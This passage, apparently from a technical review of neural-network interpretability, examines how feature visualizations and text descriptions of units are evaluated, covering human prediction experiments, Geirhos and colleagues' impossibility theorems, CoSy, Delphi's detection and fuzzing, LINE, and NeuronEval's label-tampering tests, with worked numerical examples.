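"Plausibility" here is a calculated distance, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for how convincing people find an explanation. Neither is the same as faithfulness. Suppose a network has learned to recognize boats by a photographer's watermark. A faithful visualization of its "boat" unit would show the watermark. It would do badly on all three scores, because it would look unlike photographs of boats and other classifiers would probably not recognize it. A realistic picture of a boat would score well even though it didn't show what the unit detects. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal such a shortcut, and that their scores could then penalize it. They left out methods that use an image generator because these would inevitably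 score best on realism.

Their own measurements show that realism and activation conflict. In a separate test on FlexiViT, the full method reached an activation of 5.12 and a plausibility score of 572 (lower is better). Removing the random cropping and noise used during optimization, along with a final step that hides unimportant areas, raised the activation to 11.7 but worsened the plausibility score to 707. The more natural image is therefore far from the input that activates the unit most, which feature visualization is supposed to find.

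The best evidence for MACO comes from Fel and colleagues, who repeated the occlusion task with 174 participants and output units from three networks. Participants chose correctly significantly more often with MACO's images than with the older method's images, and their accuracy with the older method's images did not differ significantly from their accuracy with no images. This suggests that better optimized images can help, although the experiment covered only output units and had no condition with natural photographs.

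### Usefulness to people and faithfulness to the network

A critic could say that all of these experiments measure how useful an explanation is to people, and that usefulness is not faithfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, puts such tests under "human interpretability". It defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

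By this formula, feature visualizations had a utility of about 7 percentage points in the occlusion task. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, where the heat maps are false but helpful.

The reply is that participants in these tasks predict which image has the higher activation, rather than judging the explanation, and their answers are scored against the network's actual activations. A picture that looks convincing but suggests the wrong rule should lead to wrong predictions, so the test can refute it. Zimmermann and colleagues call their task "objective" in this sense. The reply is strong for explanations of units, because their purpose is to let a reader predict activations.

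A low score can also occur when someone misunderstands a faithful image, so the poor results for feature visualizations do not prove that the images misrepresent the units. The results do show that the visualizations give people little help in predicting how a unit will respond to new photographs, which is reason enough not to rely on them alone.

A high score is good evidence that the reader has learned something true, as long as people without the explanation do much worse. But what the reader has learned may be incomplete, like "dog", or may be about something that only accompanies the cause, like grass. Testing with photographs from the unit's whole range of responses would help with the first problem, and editing the photographs would help with the second. The 82 and 92 percent scores come from a task that did neither, so they are best read as upper limits on what people can predict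 from the images.

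## Does a unit's strongest input reveal its ordinary behavior?

People often failed to predict a unit's response from optimized images, but people can misread even an informative image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used a test that didn't rely on human judgment. They measured whether a network responds to an optimized image as it does to photographs. They also proved that one can infer little about a function from its highest and lowest points.

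### Following an image through the layers

If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. It may differ from a photograph in fine detail, which affects the early layers, but it should still activate the middle-layer units for parts such as paws.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on output units of Inception V1, because each output unit's class name determines which photographs to use for comparison. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each of the network's 138 layers and sublayers, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations caused by two images. Comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they sampled classes and pairs.

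A raw correlation is hard to interpret because any two photographs have something in common. They therefore rescaled it for each layer:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a visualization and photographs of its own class, s_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average for photographs of different classes. A cat visualization scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as an airplane photograph does. With made-up correlations of 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for the visualization, the score is 0.1. The ratio becomes unstable when s_same and s_diff are nearly equal, so the analysis excluded the few layers where they differed by less than 0.01.

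The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Some of the late rise results from the method itself, since it directly optimizes for a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

### What a score of zero means

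That conclusion is a little too strong. The zero point is the similarity between photographs of different classes, which includes whatever all photographs share, such as natural textures and an object set against a background. A visualization can lack these and still contain what distinguishes cats. In the made-up example, suppose a cat visualization has a correlation of 0.20 with cat photographs and 0.10 with airplane photographs. The difference of 0.10 is the same as for a real cat photograph, yet the visualization's score is 0. The check misses this because it compares visualizations only with photographs of their own class.

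The visualizations might fail merely because they are unfamiliar. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO shows only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't account for the result. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original test compared visualizations with photographs. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have been closer to the original test.

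The check does establish that these visualizations put most of the network into a different state than photographs of the class do. Further evidence is needed to claim that such an image shows how the network normally arrives at the output "cat". The result covers only one network, one visualization method and output units, and Geirhos and colleagues expect that other networks might give different results.

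Passing the test would not prove much either. They describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the image passes even though the cow is irrelevant. Natural photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically because they are natural.

### Optimized images that stay closer to photographs

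One response has been to make visualizations that the network treats more naturally. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ instead of random noise and, in simplified notation, maximizes

u(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the image close to the photograph from the network's point of view, while the rest of the formula exaggerates whatever activates the unit. On a version of the check that averages over layers, conventional visualizations again did badly. The accentuated images did better than real photographs, correlating more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other.

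This success is less impressive than it sounds, because the method starts from a photograph and its penalty rewards a kind of similarity that the check measures. When λ was zero, the similarity fell toward that of ordinary visualizations. An image that looks more typical than any real photograph may also exaggerate things that merely accompany the class. The method can also add features that the network did not detect in the original. For example, accentuating the "school bus" unit in a photograph of an iguana produces bus-like features, although the original photograph strongly suppresses that unit. *Feature Accentuation* proposes using an attribution map as a mask to hide such additions.

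The paper's experiment with human participants used photographs that strongly activate a unit but for which the unit's top examples might be a poor guide. Participants were 58.4 percent accurate with accentuated images, 55.9 percent with top-activating photographs and 50.3 percent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 5 points on each figure.

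*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with distribution matching. It records how each channel's activations in several layers are distributed for a set of reference photographs, then optimizes an image until its activations have similar distributions. An image that repeats the same eye fifty times no longer does well, because no photograph produces so many strong responses in the eye channel.

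They also fed visualizations of output units back into the network. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of *VITAL*'s images to the class they were meant to show, but only 29 percent of MACO's and 21 percent of those from the older method in *Feature Visualization*. An image optimized for "boat" can be classified as something else because the optimization raises one score without holding down the others. If "boat" reaches 40 and "lake" reaches 45, the network predicts "lake". Across five networks, the share of images classified as intended ranged from 9 to 66 percent for the two older methods, which supports the suspicion that maximization brings in a lot of irrelevant material.

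*VITAL*'s images depend heavily on the reference photographs, though. For a hidden unit, these are image patches that activate it strongly. The patches for the dog-or-car unit could all show dogs, and the generated images would then show only dogs too. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also use layer-wise relevance propagation to weight activations by their relevance to the unit, so any error in that local attribution can end up in the global explanation.

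### Knowing only the highest and lowest points

Better optimization can remove artifacts, but the resulting image still shows only what activates the unit most. For the dog-or-car unit, a perfect optimizer would produce an image that maximizes whichever of the two scores can go higher and shows nothing of the other.

Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into theorems. Let u be a unit whose inputs and activation all lie between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of the input where u is smallest, the input where it is largest, and the two activations there:

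Φ(u) = (x_min, x_max, u_min, u_max)

This is more than a single optimized image provides. A reader then uses a rule of any complexity to turn Φ(u) into a prediction g(x) for every input x. The reader's error is the largest gap between g(x) and u(x) over all inputs.

Their Proposition 1 gives the reader an easy guarantee. Predicting the midpoint everywhere, g(x) = (u_min + u_max)/2, ensures for every u that

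maxₓ |u(x) − g(x)| ≤ (u_max − u_min)/2

because no activation is farther from the midpoint than the extremes are. This prediction makes no use of what the two images show.

By Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every unit u, there is a unit v with Φ(v) = Φ(u) for which

maxₓ |v(x) − g(x)| ≥ (u_max − u_min)/2

The explanations of u and v are identical, so the reader makes the same prediction for both. The theorem still holds if the reader knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, is monotonic (never falling, or never rising, as the inputs rise), or is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces). Theorem 2 covers the easier task of deciding whether an activation is closer to u_max or to u_min. Unless u is constant, there is again a v with the same extremes for which the reader's rule gives the wrong answer at some input.

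A case with one input shows why. Suppose x measures how much of a dog is visible, from 0 for none to 1 for the whole animal. Two units respond as follows:

- The *late* unit rises slowly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.99, then shoots up to 1 at x = 1.
- The *early* unit shoots up from 0 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 0.01, then rises slowly to 1 at x = 1.

Both units activate least with no dog and most with a whole dog, so a perfect feature visualization would be the same for both. At x = 0.5, with half a dog visible, the late unit's activation is about 0.005 and the early unit's is about 0.995. A guess of 0.5 is off by about one half for each. A guess of 0.2 is better for the late unit but off by almost 0.8 for the early one. Both units are monotonic and made of two straight pieces, so knowing either fact would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues use a similar pair in their proof, with long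 flat stretches that make the gap between the two activations exactly 1.

The theorem measures error at the worst input, but using average error instead would make little difference in this example. The two units differ by 0.98 on average over the whole interval, so any prediction has an average error of at least 0.49 for one of them.

### When the extremes are enough

The table follows Geirhos and colleagues. "No" means that no rule works for every unit of that kind, but a reader who knows enough about the unit can do better.

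| What the reader knows about u | Can the reader predict u(x) approximately? | Can the reader tell which extreme u(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| Monotonic or piecewise affine | No | No |
| Convex (curving only upward) | No | No |
| Changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| Affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), several inputs | No | No |
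| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

Two points are enough to determine the affine unit with one input, because its graph is a straight line. They are not enough for a unit with two or more inputs, and a photograph has many thousands. For inputs between 0 and 1, the units 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂) both reach their minimum of 0 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and their maximum of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. But when both inputs are 1, the first outputs 0.99 and the second outputs 0.01.

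With regularization, the strongest input can reveal how an affine unit behaves. If u(x) = w·x + b and the optimizer maximizes u(x) − λ‖x‖², the best image is w/(2λ), provided that it stays within the allowed range of brightness. This image is a scaled copy of the weights, so a reader who knows λ can recover u up to the constant b. But the reader must already know that u is affine, and units deep inside a network rarely are.

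Limiting how fast a unit's activation can rise with x helps if the limit is tight. In the dog example, a limit of 1 forces u(x) = x, so the reader can predict the activation at every x. With a limit of 2, the activation halfway along could still be 0 or could already be 1, and guessing the midpoint again gives the best guarantee. The late and early units rise at a rate of about 99 in their steep parts, far above both limits.

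For convex units, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the error can be at least a quarter of the range. This doesn't settle whether a reader could do better than guessing the midpoint. In the dog example, convexity helps only at some inputs. A convex unit with these extremes must lie on or below the line u(x) = x, so at x = 0.5 a guess of 0.25 is off by at most 0.25. But the late unit and the straight line are both convex, and at x = 0.99 they differ by 0.98, so any guess there is off by at least 0.49 for one of them.

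### Worst cases and trained networks

Like the impossibility results for attributions, these theorems concern the worst case. They show that a misleading unit v exists for every rule, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often networks do learn such functions, since answering that would require knowing which functions training on realistic data tends to produce.

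Their theorem also covers networks trained to fit data as well as possible, but this is a weaker answer to the objection than it seems. The proof starts with the misleading function and constructs a dataset for which that function is the best fit. It does not show that training on ImageNet, or any other real dataset, produces such a function.

A more substantial reply is that people predicted activations from visualizations better than chance in several experiments. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of success but allows a particular reader to be right about particular units. Geirhos and colleagues add that for every unit a reader predicts correctly, there is another with the same extremes that the reader gets wrong, and nobody yet has a way to tell in advance which of the two a visualization comes from.

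The easiest of those experiments was also a weak test, because its test photographs came from opposite ends of a unit's range. In the dog example, anyone who had seen the extremes would choose correctly for both the late and the early unit, while photographs of half-hidden dogs would distinguish the two. Zimmermann and colleagues found near-chance accuracy with less extreme photographs, which fits this account. Still, above-chance accuracy suggests that real units are more predictable than the worst case, at least near their extremes.

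Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that simple functions are easier to understand from a visualization. If they are, people should do better on units that are closer to affine. For 84 units of Inception V1, they started from each unit's most strongly activating photographs, ran the usual optimization, and measured how sharply its direction turned from step to step. For an affine unit, the direction would never change. Units with less turning in the first steps were easier for people (a correlation of −0.36), but turning in later steps added little. A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had no relation to people's accuracy (a correlation of 0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because only one of the two measures was related to accuracy, and only over the first few steps.

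A network's owner can also change its visualizations with almost no effect on its behavior on natural images, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on them. For other uses, they recommend visualizations for forming hypotheses rather than confirming them, and always alongside photographs from a dataset. Adding only the top-activating photographs is not enough, because two units can share their ten strongest photographs and still respond differently to nearly everything else. Distinguishing the late unit from the early one requires photographs from the middle of the activation range.

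## How is a text description of a unit scored?

Researchers score a text description by comparing the unit's activations with judgments of which inputs fit the description. The main procedures differ mostly in where those judgments come from.

### Overlap with labeled regions

Bau and colleagues took the judgments from Broden, a collection of images that they merged from five labeled datasets. Objects, parts and materials mostly have outlines drawn to the pixel, while textures and scenes have one label for the whole image. The procedure for one channel is:

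1. Run every image through the network and find the activation T that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it reaches at least T.
3. Compare the marked pixels M(x) with the pixels L(x) that carry a concept's label, over all images x: IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|.
4. Repeat for 1,197 concepts and keep the one with the highest IoU. If it exceeds 0.04, call the channel a detector for that concept.

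The cutoff of 0.04 is low partly because the first step marks only 0.5 percent of all pixels. If a concept covers 5 percent of all pixels, a channel whose marks all fall inside the concept still gets an IoU of only 0.1, because the marked area is a tenth of the concept's area. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared.

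Using a fixed percentage also has the same problem as looking at top-activating examples. If we count whole photographs instead of pixels, the top 0.5 percent of the dog-or-car dataset is 50 photographs. If at least 50 dogs score above 8, all 50 show dogs, so "dog" gets 50/500 = 0.1 and "car" gets 0. Compositional Explanations, a later method that combines labels with AND, OR and NOT, would not help, because "dog or car" gets only 50/1,000 = 0.05. With the earlier threshold of 5, "dog or car" would get a perfect score of 1.

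This kind of scoring can match a unit only to concepts that someone has labeled. For one channel of the image network AlexNet, the procedure produced the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". But the network's own channels match more concepts than random mixtures of them do. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent.

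### Votes on the top examples

Bau and colleagues also checked their labels with crowd workers. Each worker saw 15 images with a unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them. The score is the share of labels that people accepted:

score = labels judged descriptive / labels shown

In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, which Bau and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable colors and textures in Broden. These percentages cover only the units whose meaning people had agreed on, which were 194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

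People voting on top images would approve the label "dog" for the dog-or-car unit. In the evaluation of FALCON, another description method, people also saw weakly activating images and picked the best of several methods' descriptions. The added images provide a contrast, but cars would still be missing because they activate the unit too strongly to be among the weakest images. The description people pick as best could also still be a poor one.

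### Simulating the activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4. As Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), one language model, the explainer, receives some text with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or word fragment) and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator model then receives the description and some text without the activations, and predicts a number for every token. With actual activations aᵢ, predictions pᵢ and their averages ā and p̄, the score is the Pearson correlation:

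r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Suppose a neuron's activations on "He played tight end" are 0, 0, 4 and 8. A simulator given the description "the tight end position in American football" might predict 0, 0, 5 and 5, which has a correlation of 0.90 with the real activations. Given a vaguer description, such as "football", it might predict 0, 5, 5 and 5, and the correlation would drop to 0.52. Predictions ten times as large would score the same, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their scale.

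When OpenAI announced the work, it reported results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The method worked less well on larger models.

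Some of the low scores may come from neurons that no short description fits. OpenAI said a high score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", but warned that such a description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The score emphasizes strong activations because of how the test passages are chosen. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice as mixing the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Oversampling strongly activating passages biases the score, but researchers accept this because it makes an estimate based on few passages more stable, and simulating hundreds of passages per unit takes a lot of compute.

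### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues, whose work at EleutherAI led to the Delphi system, reasoned that a good description of a sparse autoencoder feature should let a reader sort passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Such a feature is typically active in fewer than 0.01 percent of passages, so they thought most of the variation in its activation was between zero and nonzero, and they stopped trying to predict exact values.

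In *detection*, a judge model receives the description and five passages, and says whether each passage fits the description. In one example, the description is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The judge should say yes to a passage about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each passage has the same chance of activating the unit, whatever the other four are, so the judge cannot work out an answer by counting its other answers.

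In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. A mark on "tight end" is correct, but a mark on "about" in a passage on offensive line coaches is wrong, even though the passage is about football.

Both tests can be scored by accuracy. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples,

accuracy = ½ × (share of correct examples accepted + share of incorrect examples rejected)

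The two tests miss different errors. A judge can pass detection without knowing which token matters, while a description can pass fuzzing by naming the token but not the context. For the tight end feature, "the word *end*" would probably do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, because "end" appears in many passages that have nothing to do with football. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests. They also tried two others, one that measures whether the description makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict, and one that compares numerical summaries of the description and the passage.

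Their choice of test passages matters at least as much as the yes-or-no format. To compare ways of writing descriptions, they used 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, with ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. If the dog-or-car unit were tested this way on photographs, about half of the activating examples would show cars, depending on how the tenths are drawn. A judge with the label "dog" would accept about 50 of the 100 activating photographs and reject all 100 non-activating ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent, whereas testing only on the top photographs would give 100 percent.

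The same sampling showed that descriptions a model had written from top examples alone were better at ruling out non-activating passages, but their accuracy fell faster on passages that activated the feature weakly. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more, though some became too broad to be meaningful.

Accuracy on a balanced sample can be misleading for rare features. Suppose a feature is active in about one of every 10,000 ordinary passages, and a judge accepts 90 percent of activating passages and 5 percent of the others. The judge's accuracy on a balanced sample is 92.5 percent, but in 10,000 ordinary passages it would wrongly accept about 500. Sampling at the natural rate doesn't solve the problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample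 of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing no activating token, in which case it can't test the description.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. For 100,000 features with 100 passages each, Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676 with the open model Llama 70B. Simulation with the same model would cost $3,600 if it predicted all tokens in one pass, or $18,700 token by token. The one-pass version needs token probabilities that providers of the leading closed models did not release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama, so Paulo and colleagues thought it fairer to compare simulation by Claude with detection and fuzzing by Llama. In that comparison, simulation costs between about 50 and more than 300 times as much.

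Human raters judged 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text to fully describing the activation, to check whether the scores that need less compute agree with people's. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The two other tests had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.32. With 81 descriptions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 could easily be chance, but the gap to the last two is probably real.

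### Generating inputs from the description

The procedures so far judge existing inputs. Kopf and colleagues make new ones, so that the judgment is built into the input. Their test, CoSy (short for Concept Synthesis), has three steps:

1. Put the description into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and have a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, produce 50 pictures.
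2. Run these synthetic pictures through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the unit's activation on each.
3. Measure how far the synthetic activations exceed the control activations.

They use two measures for the last step. The first is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUC, which has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pair every synthetic picture with every control photograph and count the pairs in which the synthetic picture has the higher activation:

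AUC = pairs with the synthetic activation higher / all pairs

For example, suppose the control activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the synthetic activations are 0.4 and 0.6. The 0.4 is higher than three of the four controls, and the 0.6 is higher than all four. The synthetic activation is therefore higher in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and a description unrelated to the unit should give about 0.5.

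The second measure is the *mean activation difference*, or MAD:

MAD = (average synthetic activation − average control activation) / standard deviation of the control activations

In the same example, the averages are 0.5 and 0.275 and the standard deviation is about 0.171, so the MAD is about 1.32. If the 0.6 were 6 instead, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the MAD would rise to about 17. AUC therefore measures how reliably the pictures activate the unit, while MAD measures how strongly they activate it.

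The procedure depends on the network responding to synthetic pictures much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues tested this on 50 output classes in each of four networks. Synthetic pictures of a class activated its unit slightly more than photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Among the prompts tested, the close-up prompt gave the most realistic results for ImageNet's objects, "photo of [concept]" worked better for scenes, and "a painting of [concept]" did worst on both.

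They then scored output units with their true class names and with randomly chosen ones. In ResNet18, true names had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, while random names had averages of 0.47 and −0.11. The other three networks had similar AUCs, 0.99 for true names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones.

This check is necessary but easy, because a random class name is usually wrong in every respect. The dog-or-car unit is a harder case. Suppose synthetic dogs and cars activate it just as real ones do, the activations are spread evenly over their ranges, and the 10,000 photographs are the control set. Then "dog" gets an AUC of about 0.97 and "car" about 0.93. A set with equal numbers of dog and car pictures, made from the complete description "dog or car", gets 0.95. The complete description scores lower than "dog" because it adds inputs with weaker activations, and the test doesn't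 penalize "dog" for leaving out the cars.

### Which description methods score best

Kopf and colleagues compared three ways of describing units, using 50 randomly chosen units from the second-to-last layer of each network. INVERT picks the label whose images the unit separates best from all other images. CLIP-Dissect matches a list of words to the images that activate the unit most, using CLIP, a network that rates how well a text fits an image. MILAN writes free-form captions with a model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. The table gives the average AUC.

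| Network and training data | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

MILAN clearly ranks last, although its abstract captions are hard for an image generator to draw. The order of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect is much less certain. INVERT chooses its labels by maximizing an AUC, so a benchmark that reports AUC favors it, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP-Dissect scored highest by MAD on all four convolutional networks.

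In a second comparison they added FALCON and tested ResNet18 from its first block of layers to its output. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect stayed ahead throughout, while MILAN and FALCON often scored close to chance. All the methods did worse in the lower layers, and the drop was clearer in MAD than in AUC. The image generator may explain some of this, since a texture or an edge is harder to describe in a prompt than a submarine. But crowd workers in Bau and colleagues' study, which used no generator, also accepted fewer labels in the first layer than in the last. The difficulty with lower layers is therefore probably real, though CoSy may exaggerate it.

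### How methods from 2026 are scored

Recent description methods generate images during the search for a description. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, half of them high-scoring and half random. A small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it, and the unit's average activation on those images is the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the method selects the concept with the highest score. For one unit, the early entries included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model had proposed a quarter of the selected descriptions.

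On CoSy, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 over six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which captions cropped images and summarizes the captions. A software bug affected DnD's results on the transformers. Some of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also comes from the vocabularies used. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed class names that Kopf and colleagues had added for those two methods, so that each method used its own default list. This left INVERT with only ImageNet's object names for describing networks trained on scenes, while LINE started from the same names but could generate others.

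LINE's search and CoSy's test also use the same image generator, so LINE can outscore other methods partly by finding words that this generator turns into pictures that strongly activate the unit. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator in LINE, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also note that neither AUC nor MAD passes all of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks.

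They therefore added a simulation test with no generated images. SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, rates how well each real photograph fits the description, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. LINE again came first overall, but the correlations are tiny. The paper reports them multiplied by ten, so LINE's 0.47 is a correlation of about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for DnD and 0.02 for the other two. Zaigrajew and colleagues take this as evidence that LINE's concepts match the full range of activations. A correlation of 0.05 is hardly enough to show this, although a poor simulator could also keep it low.

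Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated pictures to reject descriptions. They first keep only units whose 99th-percentile activation is well above their median. For each of these, they crop the 20 most activating images to the relevant region, group similar crops, and have CLIP choose two concepts per group. The test of a concept is its *activation rate*:

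activation rate = generated pictures with activation above T / all generated pictures

Here T is the activation level that the unit exceeds on only 1 percent of real photographs. For one unit in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26. Both descriptions came from the unit's most activating images, so a vote on those images might have accepted both.

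The activation rate can be stricter than AUC. If every synthetic picture activated the unit exactly at the 95th percentile of the control photographs, the AUC would be 0.95 and the activation rate would be zero. But the activation rate shares CoSy's limitation of testing only inputs that fit the description.

In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.29 percent for the new method and 57.91 percent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the others. But the new method's verification step raises its average. Ji and colleagues calculate an initial average, discard the concepts below it, and then average the rest. If four concepts had rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, this would raise the average from 50 to 70 percent without improving any description. Without the verification step, the new method's average is 72.87 percent, which is fairer to compare with 57.91 unless the other methods' results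 were filtered in the same way. The method's first step also raises this average by setting aside units without a clear preference.

Their method also depends on what the image generator can produce. The average activation rate was 84.40 percent for a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75.45 percent for the same design trained on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell from 56.90 to 43.16 percent. The generated pictures looked little like real aerial views, so a correct description could fail because its pictures were wrong.

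Neuroscientists have begun to use the same kind of test. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used networks trained to predict the responses of individual neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million that activated it most and the 15 that activated it least. A language model summarized the captions of each set, and an image generator made pictures from the two summaries. In the visual area V4, pictures generated from the summary of the most activating photographs drove 96.1 percent of the 205 modeled neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10 percent for random photographs.

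The second summary covers the low end of the range, which CoSy and the activation rate leave out. In V4, its pictures pushed 97.6 percent of the neurons below the 5th percentile. In V1, an earlier area that responds to simpler patterns, they did this for only 56 percent, perhaps because what suppresses these neurons is hard to describe in words. All of these responses are the networks' predictions and have yet to be confirmed in the monkeys' own neurons.

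## Which scores notice a wrong description?

People voting on the dog-or-car unit's top photographs would accept the label "dog", and CoSy's AUC ranks "dog" above "dog or car". A sound score should rank "dog or car" higher because it is the complete description. Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scoring formulas reliably go down when a description gets worse.

### Two lists and a formula

In the NeuronEval framework, nearly every scoring procedure compares two lists. The first, a, holds the unit's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The second, c, records the described concept's presence in each input, either as 0 or 1 or as a probability. A metric is a formula that turns the two lists into one score. Procedures differ in the metric, the dataset, the source of c, and whether each entry represents a whole image, a pixel or a token. Separating these choices lets researchers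 test the metric by itself.

In their example, the dataset's six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on pets, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). For the description "dog", c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and for "animal" every entry of c is 1. *Recall* is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. *Precision* is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit.

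| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three activating images show animals, and "dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit. Only intersection over union (IoU) gives "pet" a higher score than every other description.

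The names here are for the case where the activation counts as the truth and the description as the prediction. Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps the two names. Under either convention, a vote on a unit's top images measures only the first column of the table, because the voters never see images that leave the unit inactive.

### Deleting and adding labels

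The two label-tampering tests extend this example to any unit with a known or best-fitting concept. The *missing-labels test* deletes about half of the 1s in c to simulate a description that is too specific. The *extra-labels test* roughly doubles the number of 1s to simulate one that is too general.

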